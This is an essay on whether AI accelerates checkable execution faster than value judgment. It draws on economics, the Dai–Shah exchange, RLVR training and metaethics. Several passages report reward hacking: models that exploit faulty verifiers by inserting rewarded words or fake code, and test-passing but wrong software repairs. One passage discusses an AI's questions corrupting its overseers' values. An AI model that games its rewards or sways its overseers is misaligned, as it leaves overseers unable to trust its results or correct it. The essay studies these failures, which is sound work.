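# Does AI speed up execution more than judgment?

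## What does it mean for AI to speed up execution more than judgment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes many kinds of work faster, but there is no reason to expect it to speed them all up equally. A number of philosophers, economists and AI researchers think it speeds up work whose results someone can check, such as engineering, logistics and data analysis, much more than it speeds up judgment about what is worth doing. If so, people would gain new powers faster than they work out how to use them.

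The claim has to be a comparison to be falsifiable. It is that AI multiplies the pace of execution by a larger factor than the pace of value judgment. Pace means how soon a person, group or machine reaches a result of a given quality, so getting a bad answer instantly doesn't count as a speed-up. If AI sped up work on moral questions as much as it sped up building bridges, the claim would be false, even if engineers still finished bridges long before ethicists finished arguments.

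### One vaccination campaign, three kinds of work

Take a health ministry that has a new vaccine and too few doses for everybody.

Some of the ministry's work is execution, or carrying out a goal somebody has already set. Execution includes planning, building, routing and calculating. Once the ministry knows how many doses each clinic should get, software can propose delivery routes, and the ministry can score each route by the number of doses that arrive on time.

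Other work requires instrumental judgment, which is the ability to judge which approach, experiment or project will best serve a given goal. For example, the ministry has to decide whether to open fixed sites or send out vans, and whether a pilot in one district is worth a two-week delay. Scientists call this skill "research taste" in their own work. Later events eventually give some evidence about whether such a judgment was right, but often late, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have gone.

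Value judgment is deciding which goals are worth having and how to weigh them against each other. For example, the first doses could go to the people most likely to die, those with the most years ahead of them, nurses, or the districts that the ministry neglected last time. The ministry can't choose among these by counting how many doses were delivered on time.

The standard formula for choice under uncertainty shows where each kind of work enters. It tells the decision maker to choose the action *a* that maximises

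Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

where *s* runs over the states the world might be in (the virus spreads fast, or it spreads slowly), p(s) is the probability of each state, and u(a, s) is how good it would be to have taken action *a* in that state. AI can improve the estimates p. It can also enlarge the set of feasible actions, say by helping chemists make a vaccine that survives without refrigeration, and it can search a set of plans too large for anyone to go through by hand. Instrumental judgment picks out the actions that deserve a close look and supplies rough probabilities where data are thin. Value judgment supplies u.

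An invented example shows how much the decision can depend on that last term. Suppose that vaccinating the oldest people first would prevent 100 deaths if the virus spreads fast and 60 if it spreads slowly, while vaccinating working-age adults first would prevent 70 and 30. Each older person saved would live another 10 years on average, and each younger one another 40. The first plan prevents more deaths at either speed, but the second saves more years of life, by 2,800 to 1,000 if the virus spreads fast and by 1,200 to 600 if it spreads slowly. Even a perfect forecast of the epidemic would not help the ministry choose between the plans, because the choice depends on whether it counts deaths or years of life.

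The formula separates facts from values more sharply than real decisions do. Ministers rarely specify u in advance. They may not realize they care about remote villages until a route planner shows them a schedule that serves those villages last, in which case better execution has helped their value judgment a little. And someone who thinks a lottery is the only fair way to hand out scarce doses may object to adding up benefits at all.

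### Prediction and judgment in economics

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb draw a related distinction in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). They start from the same formula, but textbooks treat u as known, and they ask how a decision maker comes to know it. They define judgment as the process of working out the payoff of each action in each state, which takes effort. Prediction is information about which state holds, and recent AI makes it easy to obtain. In one of their examples, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Software estimates the chance of fraud, but the bank still has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In another, a liver scan shows a mass with a 66.6 percent chance of being benign and a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant. Whether to do a biopsy depends on how bad it is to cut into a harmless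 mass compared with missing a cancer.

Agrawal and colleagues' basic model shows how prediction can raise the value of judgment. A safe action yields S in every state. A risky action yields either R or r, with R > S > r, and judgment means working out which it yields in each state. Before judging, the decision maker knows only that the risky action has probability v of yielding R in any given state. Suppose S = 6, R = 10, r = 0 and v = ½, with two equally likely states. Without judgment, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision maker chooses the safe action and gets 6. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't change this, because the risky action's expected payoff is 5 in either state. Leaving aside the effort it takes, judgment raises the average payoff to 7 without the forecast and 8 with it, so the forecast adds 1 only for someone who has worked out the payoffs. They conclude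 that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult.

This is helpful, but it supports the claim about AI less than it might seem to. The economists' "judgment" covers more than value judgments. A bank that works out what an angry customer costs already has profit as its goal and is estimating a fact about its future profits. More importantly, the model assumes that only humans can judge, on the grounds that in 2019 an AI had no way to infer humans' utility functions. The model shows what follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that AI cannot judge.

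Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later relaxed the assumption in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), which separates implementation skill from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to spot something to improve, and payoff judgment is the ability to know which action to take in a given state. They write that generative AI provides aspects of both. In the simplest version of their model, a worker spots the next improvement with probability γ, gains M from each one, and stops at the first failure, so the whole process is worth γM/(1 − γ). A tool that raises M by one unit therefore adds one unit for a worker with γ = 0.5 and nine units for a worker with γ = 0.9. The worker with better judgment gains much more from the tool, but this judgment is instrumental, meaning that it serves a goal the worker already has, such as a better product for the designer or a healthier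 patient for the physician in the paper's examples.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) rejects the view that AI makes prediction plentiful while judgment stays scarce. It argues that an AI model that ranks job applications or writes a peer review is producing "competent-looking judgment, at scale", at almost no cost, and that the scarce things are now verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance. If "judgment" means verdicts with reasons attached, this seems right, and it would be wrong to say that judgment has lagged behind. But the supply of competent-looking verdicts can explode while the supply of good ones barely grows, and telling them apart takes a further skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes two abilities that "judgment" can refer to: preference-setting, which is close to value judgment, and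 verification competence, the skill of evaluating output. An official who spots an error in the ministry's route plan is using verification competence, which would not help the official decide whether nurses go first.

### An AI's judgment, a person's and a society's

"Judgment" also leaves open whose judgment it is, and AI could speed up one party's without doing much for another's.

An AI system has its own judgment, in the sense that the ministry can ask a model to rank the priority groups and get a ranking with reasons within a minute. The quality of the ranking, and whether it improves with each new generation of models, matters much more here than how fast the model replies.

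AI can also help a person deliberate, which means weighing reasons and reaching a judgment. The minister might use a model to collect objections, test a principle on awkward cases, or find out what neighbouring countries came to regret. The minister still does the judging, but AI has sped it up if a view that would have taken a month now takes a week and is no worse.

A society's collective decision involves more people and more steps. Cabinet, parliament, courts and public consultation may all play a part, and the people who have to wait for their doses need some reason to accept the outcome, or at least the procedure. AI can draft the consultation paper overnight, but it is much less clear that AI can shorten the weeks people spend reading it and sending in their objections.

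A minister could ignore a model's excellent advice, or decide in an afternoon and then wait a year for parliament. Judgment can also fall behind when everyone involved judges well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a person who can judge the output of one AI agent can't keep up when a hundred agents work at once. If a hundred AI planners sent the minister sensible proposals, the backlog would grow even though the minister's judgment was as good as ever. Better moral reasoning in the planners might not reduce that backlog at all unless the minister were also willing to delegate.

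### From differential technological development to the gap

The worry is older than present-day AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons. The term dates from that paper, but Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, remarks that the concept is older. Bostrom compared technologies with one another and did not yet include judgment about ends in the comparison.

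Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a good outcome from very advanced AI also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory beforehand. They recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. Convergence Analysis treats Bostrom's "differential technological development" as a special case of their idea, and both as part of a broader "differential progress", which could also include changes such as the spread of democracy.

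Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik, compares the growth of technology as a whole with the growth of wisdom. It opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Tomasik asks the reader to imagine people in the Middle Ages who develop technology so fast that they are on the verge of building general AI. He thinks their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but less than they actually did over the following centuries. He admits that a richer world is probably more reflective, but asks whether a given percentage of economic growth brings more wisdom when it comes quickly or slowly. He reaches no clear verdict on whether faster growth is good overall. He also notes that some technology spreads wisdom faster, such as the Internet,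 which made Wikipedia possible.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, tied the worry closely to AI in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Dai argued that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions, and that competition and poor coordination make it easy for something to go wrong before people find them. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a more recent interview with Dai, takes up the still-open question of whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. This question matters more if, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI compresses decades of development into years or months.

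In the comments on Dai's 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noticed that he had been conflating two claims. The first is that technological progress will be faster than philosophical progress. The second is that AI will make the gap between them grow faster than it otherwise would. Shah called the second "the actually-relevant" one and asked Dai for arguments for it.

The claim that technology advances faster than philosophy is much weaker than the claim that AI speeds up technology more. The first could be true without AI, and already was if Asimov was right, so it can't show that AI makes anything worse. Suppose that without AI, technology advances four steps a decade and philosophy one. If AI triples both rates, technology advances twelve steps and philosophy three, so the ratio is still four to one. If AI triples technology's rate and multiplies philosophy's by six, technology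 advances twelve steps and philosophy six. Technology is still faster, but the ratio has fallen to two to one. AI speeds up technology more only if it multiplies philosophy's rate by a smaller number, for example by doubling it to two steps while tripling technology's to twelve.

The size of the gap between technology and philosophy can matter as well as the ratio of their speeds. If AI triples both speeds, the gap grows by nine steps a decade instead of three. Anyone who thinks institutions need years to adapt, however good the ideas available, has reason to worry about that too. But slowing everything down equally would address this worry, whereas whether AI favours execution is a question about the ratio. Margondai and colleagues raise a related objection to a similar slogan, that "the human-AI gap is widening". They find it wrong on some metrics, hard to prove as stated, or true only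 under conditions that its supporters seldom specify.

Shah guessed that the ratio might not get worse. Humans seem fairly good at technology and bad at philosophy, and AI would probably be similar. The gap might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophical progress, which may leave more room for improvement. Shah described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong. Wei Dai agreed that the problem does not begin with AI, but thought that moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up without AI. One reason was that developers may spend more on technical ability because the market pays more for it. Dai's main reason was that experiments and real-world outcomes keep technological progress from going wrong when developers push it hard with machine learning, and philosophy has no equivalent checks.

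## Why does checkable feedback make AI improve faster?

Dai expects philosophy to fall behind mainly because of how developers train AI models. If a program can tell whether an attempt at a task succeeded, a developer can have a model attempt the task millions of times and strengthen whatever worked. Checkable feedback is a signal inexpensive and reliable enough to use that often. A verifier is whatever supplies that signal, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or an answer key.

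### Training a model on its own attempts

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which now underpins most open reasoning models, as Gupta and Joshi note in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
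3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The developer then repeats this with other problems. In symbols, the adjustment after G attempts y₁, …, y_G is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

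where θ stands for the parameters, rᵢ is the reward of attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the group's average reward, and π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes that attempt. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely, and η sets the size of the step. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

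Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each passing attempt 0.75 and each failing one −0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success three times as hard as it pushes it away from each failure. If six of eight attempts pass later on, successes get 0.25 and failures −0.75, so each failure has the stronger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

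When answers can be checked automatically, a model can learn from its own attempts without human-written solutions to imitate. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero this way because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Scoring the attempts by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 44 years of full-time work.

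DeepSeek then built the main R1 model in stages, which allows a rough comparison of training with and without an answer key. In a stage aimed at reasoning, AIME accuracy rose from 59.0 to 74.0 percent, while the score on ArenaHard, where GPT-4 judges answers to general requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage added rewards from a model trained to predict which answers a judge would prefer. ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that stage, while AIME rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. This suggests that a model can improve at tasks without an answer key, although some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that other models rate highly. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

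A verifier helps only if the AI sometimes succeeds. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that RLVR can make a rare successful approach common but can't create one that the AI never tries. If an AI solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, eight attempts will all fail 99 percent of the time.

### Random errors and biases

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong answer earns e, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

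(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

In the earlier example of eight attempts, two of them right, if e is 0.25 the judge rewards on average 1.5 of the two right answers and 1.5 of the six wrong ones, so half of the rewards go to wrong answers. The model can still learn, because a right answer earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.25, and this difference adds up over many groups. At e = 0.4 the difference falls to 0.2, and detecting it with the same confidence takes eight times as many graded answers. At e = 0.5 the verdicts carry no information, and above that a wrong answer is more likely to be rewarded than a right one, so training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

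If the judge accepts wrong answers at rate FP (false positives) and rejects right ones at rate FN (false negatives), the factor becomes J = 1 − FP − FN. Rad and colleagues derived this for GRPO, then trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for real verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.9. A language model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so J was about 0.5.

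Training can succeed despite many random errors in the feedback. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 percent, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

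Bias is a different problem because more samples don't correct it. If a judge rewards every answer that contains a certain word, it will still do so after a million samples. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding faults to a verifier that otherwise correctly checked answers to sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier rewarded any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly kept its arithmetic intact, but it stopped improving too early. When the rewarded word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a sound verifier.

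Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The verifier's error rate at the start of training also didn't predict the result well. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

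Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot, in general, detect such a bias by collecting more of the verifier's verdicts. The verifier could give the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong. Training would then run the same way and leave the same records in both cases, so the developer couldn't use those records to tell which case is real. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell. Moya and colleagues reversed this with audits, in which they compared some of the accepted answers with the truth. An audit needs a source of truth other than the verifier.

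However, a higher score after training doesn't always mean that the model learned from the feedback. Gupta and Joshi report that a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, against 29.1 points from correct ones. Other families of models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the test may have been in the model's earlier training data. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems.

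### Searching with an imperfect judge

A verifier is also useful after training, because a user can ask for many attempts and keep one that passes. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5 percent of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With a perfect verifier to identify a correct attempt, the user would therefore get a solution about 99.4 percent of the time.

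Now replace the perfect verifier with a judge that accepts 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The judge accepts 35 of the right ones and 285 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 35 times in 320, or about 11 percent of the time. Making a million attempts doesn't help, because the right and wrong acceptances grow together. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts, if the user picks at random among the accepted ones:

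(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (0.035 in the example), and *s* is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong (0.32). Ten attempts give 10.7 percent, and infinitely many give 10.9 percent.

A stricter judge would help far more than extra attempts. If the judge accepted only 1 percent of wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right 79 percent of the time. If it accepted every right answer but still accepted 30 percent of wrong ones, the figure would rise only to 15 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about software, that a user can make up for wrongly rejected answers by trying again, but not for wrongly accepted ones. The paper assigned a penalty to buggy programs that passed the tests, and found that the best number of attempts was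 often below ten even when computing was free.

A passing answer is most likely to be wrong on hard problems, where a long search looks most attractive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a problem needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is a mistake. If a judge accepts all right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, about 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong on a problem the model solves half the time, compared with 91 percent on a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts.

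Collecting more verdicts on an answer helps only if the verdicts are independent. If the 70/30 judge's mistakes were independent each time, taking the majority of nine verdicts would raise the share of right answers among accepted ones from 11 to 32 percent. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using nine verdicts instead of one changed the success rate there by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

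The 99.4 percent figure is also a best case, since it holds only if the 5 percent applies to one particular problem. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of maths problems 27 percent of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96 percent of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

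### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned observations like these into a general rule. His "verifier's law" holds that how easily developers can train AI to do something is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

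- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps the best ones, works on problems of this kind. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of software tests.

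Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*. He says how far an AI can practise a task depends on whether the task is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). When a task doesn't meet these conditions, he thinks developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks carry over.

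Both lists are rules of thumb from people who have watched a lot of training runs, and "proportional" is meant loosely. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. With few of them to compare against, we can see that AI does well where checking is easy, but not how badly it does elsewhere.

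Easy checking isn't sufficient either. A computer can test a guess at a long random password in a fraction of a second, but a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. Progress also depends on what developers choose to work on. In a talk summarized in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy named the labs' priorities and economic value as two other reasons why models improve in some areas first. For example, GPT-4 reportedly played better chess than its predecessor because OpenAI had added chess data to its training. If the most checkable tasks are also the most profitable, it is hard to say how much of the progress on them is due to the checking.

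### Which work meets the conditions?

Feedback in engineering ranges from nearly ideal to quite poor. A proof checker can establish that a program meets its formal specification, though not that the specification describes what the customer wanted. Most software relies on tests instead, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places it in a middle ground, where automatic checking is easier than for ordinary prose but less thorough than for a formal proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a well-known software benchmark in which an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. Checks can also be too slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took so long. Outside software, an engineer can simulate the load on a bridge in minutes but may wait decades to see how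 the bridge ages.

In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, expects these differences to decide which programming jobs will be easy for AI in the long run. He says AI agents are already good at making programs run faster, where a benchmark measures the result. They are worse at designing a system's overall structure, which people tend to judge by feel, and at programs that do several things at once, where a mistake can corrupt data without anyone noticing. He predicts that websites will be harder for AI than the system software beneath them, because only people can say whether a website is pleasant to use, and people are slow and inconsistent. Wei, by contrast, uses a website as an example of something that takes years to build but that any layperson can check quickly. Wei means quickly compared with building it. A check that takes a few minutes is still far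 too slow for training that has to repeat it five million times.

Logistics seems better suited to checkable feedback, at least in simulation. The health ministry's route planner can propose a schedule, simulate it, count the doses that arrive on time and try again, thousands of times an hour. But if the simulation omits the fact that a road floods every spring, the planner may learn to send everything down that road, much as Egashira's models learned to write "python". The ministry also had to decide beforehand to measure success by on-time doses.

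How quickly an analysis can be checked depends on the question. Software can quickly and repeatedly test a forecasting method on past epidemics that weren't used to develop it, but a forecast of next winter's epidemic can't be checked until next winter. Questions about cause and effect can take much longer. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

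Value judgment passes several of these tests. A developer could ask a model a thousand times whether nurses should get the first doses, and have another model score every answer against written criteria within the hour. The task would be resettable, fast and easy to scale, and the scores would rank the answers. But it fails Wei's first condition, because people disagree about what a good answer is. It also seems to fail the fourth, because nobody can tell how closely the scores track quality without some answers already known to be good. Agreement among the judges wouldn't be enough, since most of Iyengar's judges sometimes accepted the same wrong answer. An answer key exposes that kind of shared mistake on a maths problem, but to check a model's answers about nurses the same way, the developer would already need to know who should go first.

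## Does value judgment really lack such feedback?

Wei Dai thinks the problem with the nurses is a general one. Dai made the argument mostly in the 2019 exchange with Rohin Shah, and a critic can attack its premises separately:

1. Machine learning tends to go wrong when developers push it hard, or when a model meets cases unlike its training data, unless something corrects it.
2. Science and engineering have ground truth to do the correcting, meaning facts that don't depend on the judge's opinion. Experiments and real-world outcomes reveal these facts, and simulations often come close.
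3. Philosophy, which includes ethics, has no counterpart to this.
4. Developers can therefore push machine learning much harder on technology before it goes "off the rails".

AI may still be useful in ethics. Dai concludes that people will have to choose between letting philosophy fall further behind and speeding it up with machine learning at the risk of going wrong without noticing. An aircraft maker with a mistaken theory of metal fatigue finds out when a wing cracks on the test rig, but no such test would reveal a mistaken theory of whose interests count, because the aircraft would fly just as well.

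In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai says more about the third premise. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works, and Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. In mathematics, a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy, there may be no number of rounds that is sure to be enough. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its output forever. The computer has solved the problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but someone watching can never tell whether the current answer is the last one, even if it hasn't changed for three hundred years.

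A developer could try to copy the process without understanding it. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state that changes how the person does both from then on. One shortcut is to train a model to imitate the evaluating, then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai grants that this might work, but the search relies on imperfect evaluations and leaves out the other two parts. When a writer comes to believe that animal suffering matters a great deal, new arguments also occur to her, and some that used to convince her no longer do. Her essays record the arguments but not what changed in her, so a model trained on them might imitate her well only up to the point where she would have changed her mind.

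A commenter on the essay suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against each other and against examples of human reasoning held back from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could begin to trust them. Dai thought this much riskier than understanding philosophy first, because all the models might fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test.

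### The market argument

Dai's other reason was that the market pays more for technical ability, which could leave AI systems more lopsided than humans. Dai admitted that this was more a reason for general pessimism than for favouring one remedy over another, and Shah agreed.

The argument doesn't yet show that AI widens the gap. People already spend far more on technology than on philosophy. Suppose they put 99 units of effort into technology for every one they put into philosophy, and AI developers split their effort the same way. If effort is equally productive in both fields, AI would multiply both rates of progress by the same factor, and the ratio between them wouldn't change. The gap would widen only if developers neglected philosophy even more than everyone else does. They might well, since universities employ philosophers without expecting a profit from them. But a company that sells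 AI advisers has some commercial reason to care whether the advice is wise, or at least whether customers think it is.

A large enough donor could fix a shortage of money but couldn't supply an ethical ground truth to train on if none exists.

### Shah's replies

Shah doubted that technology gets so much feedback. Most new technology needs testing in the real world, which is slow and yields little data, while philosophy has a large written record, much of it on the Internet. He could therefore tell what he called a "just-so story" in which philosophy is easier to automate than technology. Dai answered that scientific and engineering papers probably outnumber philosophical ones by at least ten to one, and that technology also has experiments. Shah replied that the difference in volume only continues the present imbalance. He accepted the point about experiments for cases where developers apply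 machine learning directly to the problem.

I think Dai has the stronger argument. A model trained on philosophy papers can learn what philosophers tend to say, including any mistakes most of them share. Even a few experiments can expose a shared mistake. A drug company can screen thousands of molecules in a biased simulation and still discover the bias when it tests the best five in animals. The audits that Moya and colleagues ran served the same purpose. So developers can manage with sparse ground truth in technology, but more philosophical writing would not give them anything to check a model against.

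Shah also replied that the data are probably too sparse to attack either kind of problem directly. If AI has to work through something like human reasoning in both, Dai's point is a reason to be pessimistic about philosophy but not to expect technology to advance faster. Since 2019, developers have applied reinforcement learning directly to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Shah's reply now looks weaker for those fields, though it still has some force for drug trials and other slow experiments.

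Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected developers to produce AI in roughly the way that evolution and learning produced humans, which would give it a similar profile of abilities, including philosophy. Dai couldn't rule this out, since humans acquired their philosophical ability for "some mysterious reason" and AI might acquire it for the same one. But he thought it risky to depend on this, and asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed to help with philosophy was really helping. Shah called the mysteriousness of human philosophical ability a strong argument for Dai's side.

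*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 piece by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a fuller version of Shah's hope. Evolution favoured general reasoning because it was useful, and the ability to do philosophy came along with it. Our ancestors didn't have more children because they could solve Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. AI developers can also aim for philosophical ability directly, which evolution never did. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent. For example, someone who assumes that foreigners' suffering doesn't count can reason flawlessly from that premise.

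### Four ways feedback can fail

"No ground truth" covers several different problems, and some of them affect science as well.

One problem is that the outcome comes too late. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, discusses this in a 2026 essay about getting AI to do what he calls "human-like philosophy". Nobody can grade a forecast of the next decade today, or confirm an argument that a future AI model is safe without deploying the model. But researchers can grade forecasts made ten years ago, or test the same style of safety argument on a deployment where less is at stake. Late feedback slows down instrumental judgment in particular.

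In ethics, Carlsmith says, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". When the vaccination campaign is over, the health ministry will know how many people died and how old they were, so it can check every forecast it made. But even after another twenty years, the death register won't show whether the ministry should have counted deaths or years of life.

People may also dispute what counts as success. Suppose the campaign prevents a thousand deaths but the poorest district gets its doses last. Everyone might accept these facts and still disagree about whether the campaign was a triumph or a disgrace. Parliament could end the practical dispute by voting on what the ministry must maximise, and software could then score plans against that target. This would be useful, but parliament would be making the value judgment with no better feedback than the ministry had.

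Agreement wouldn't prove much either. Carlsmith points out that we can observe where moral opinion settles without knowing whether it has settled in the right place. If developers reward a model for moral conclusions that most people find sensible, they may train it out of reaching conclusions that people will later welcome. A rater in 1700 might well have marked down the claim that every country should abolish slavery. A Forethought podcast episode discusses a similar worry, that selecting against moral reasoning that looks "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre.

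The hardest problem may be that giving feedback changes the judge. Suppose an official approves 40 percent of the plans that a model writes, and each batch she reads raises her approval rate by 5 percentage points. After twelve batches she approves all of them, though the plans are no better. Asking her more often would make this worse, although it usually helps when feedback is noisy. Dai raised this problem with Shah, arguing that when AI systems consult their overseers whenever they are unsure, the questions could corrupt the overseers' values. Shah thought that overseers who cared about this danger could tell a cautious AI to hold back such questions until they understood the danger better.

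A change in the judge is not necessarily corruption. The official may have become more tolerant because the plans taught her something about rural clinics. To tell learning from corruption, we would need a standard that hadn't changed along with her, and it isn't clear where we would get one.

These problems apply to less of moral life than it might seem, because people who think they disagree about values often disagree about facts too. One minister might want to serve the neglected districts first because she thinks it will restore their trust in the health service. Another might oppose it because he expects the doses to spoil on the way. Surveys and thermometers can help test these predictions. If AI gets the facts to the ministers sooner, their overall judgment will improve faster, even if AI doesn't help them decide what the ministry owes to people it has neglected.

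### What would count as feedback?

Whether a moral question has a right answer to check against depends on what values are, which is the subject of metaethics.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anybody's attitudes. If they are right, ethics has a ground truth, but that alone doesn't give a developer access to it. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks people do know moral truths, replies that we know many things we can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't spring into existence five minutes ago complete with signs of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, at least in principle, create an AI that gets the important moral questions right.

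These examples show that knowledge doesn't always need a verifier, but it is less clear that they help with training, because hardly anyone disputes them. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability in which a sleeper may wake up once or twice without remembering. Philosophers still disagree about it, and some are just as confident of the other answer. If two AI models gave different answers to that problem, or to the question about the nurses, one of them might be right, but a developer deciding which to reward would have no independent way to tell which one. So even if realism is true, the training problem might remain much as Dai described it.

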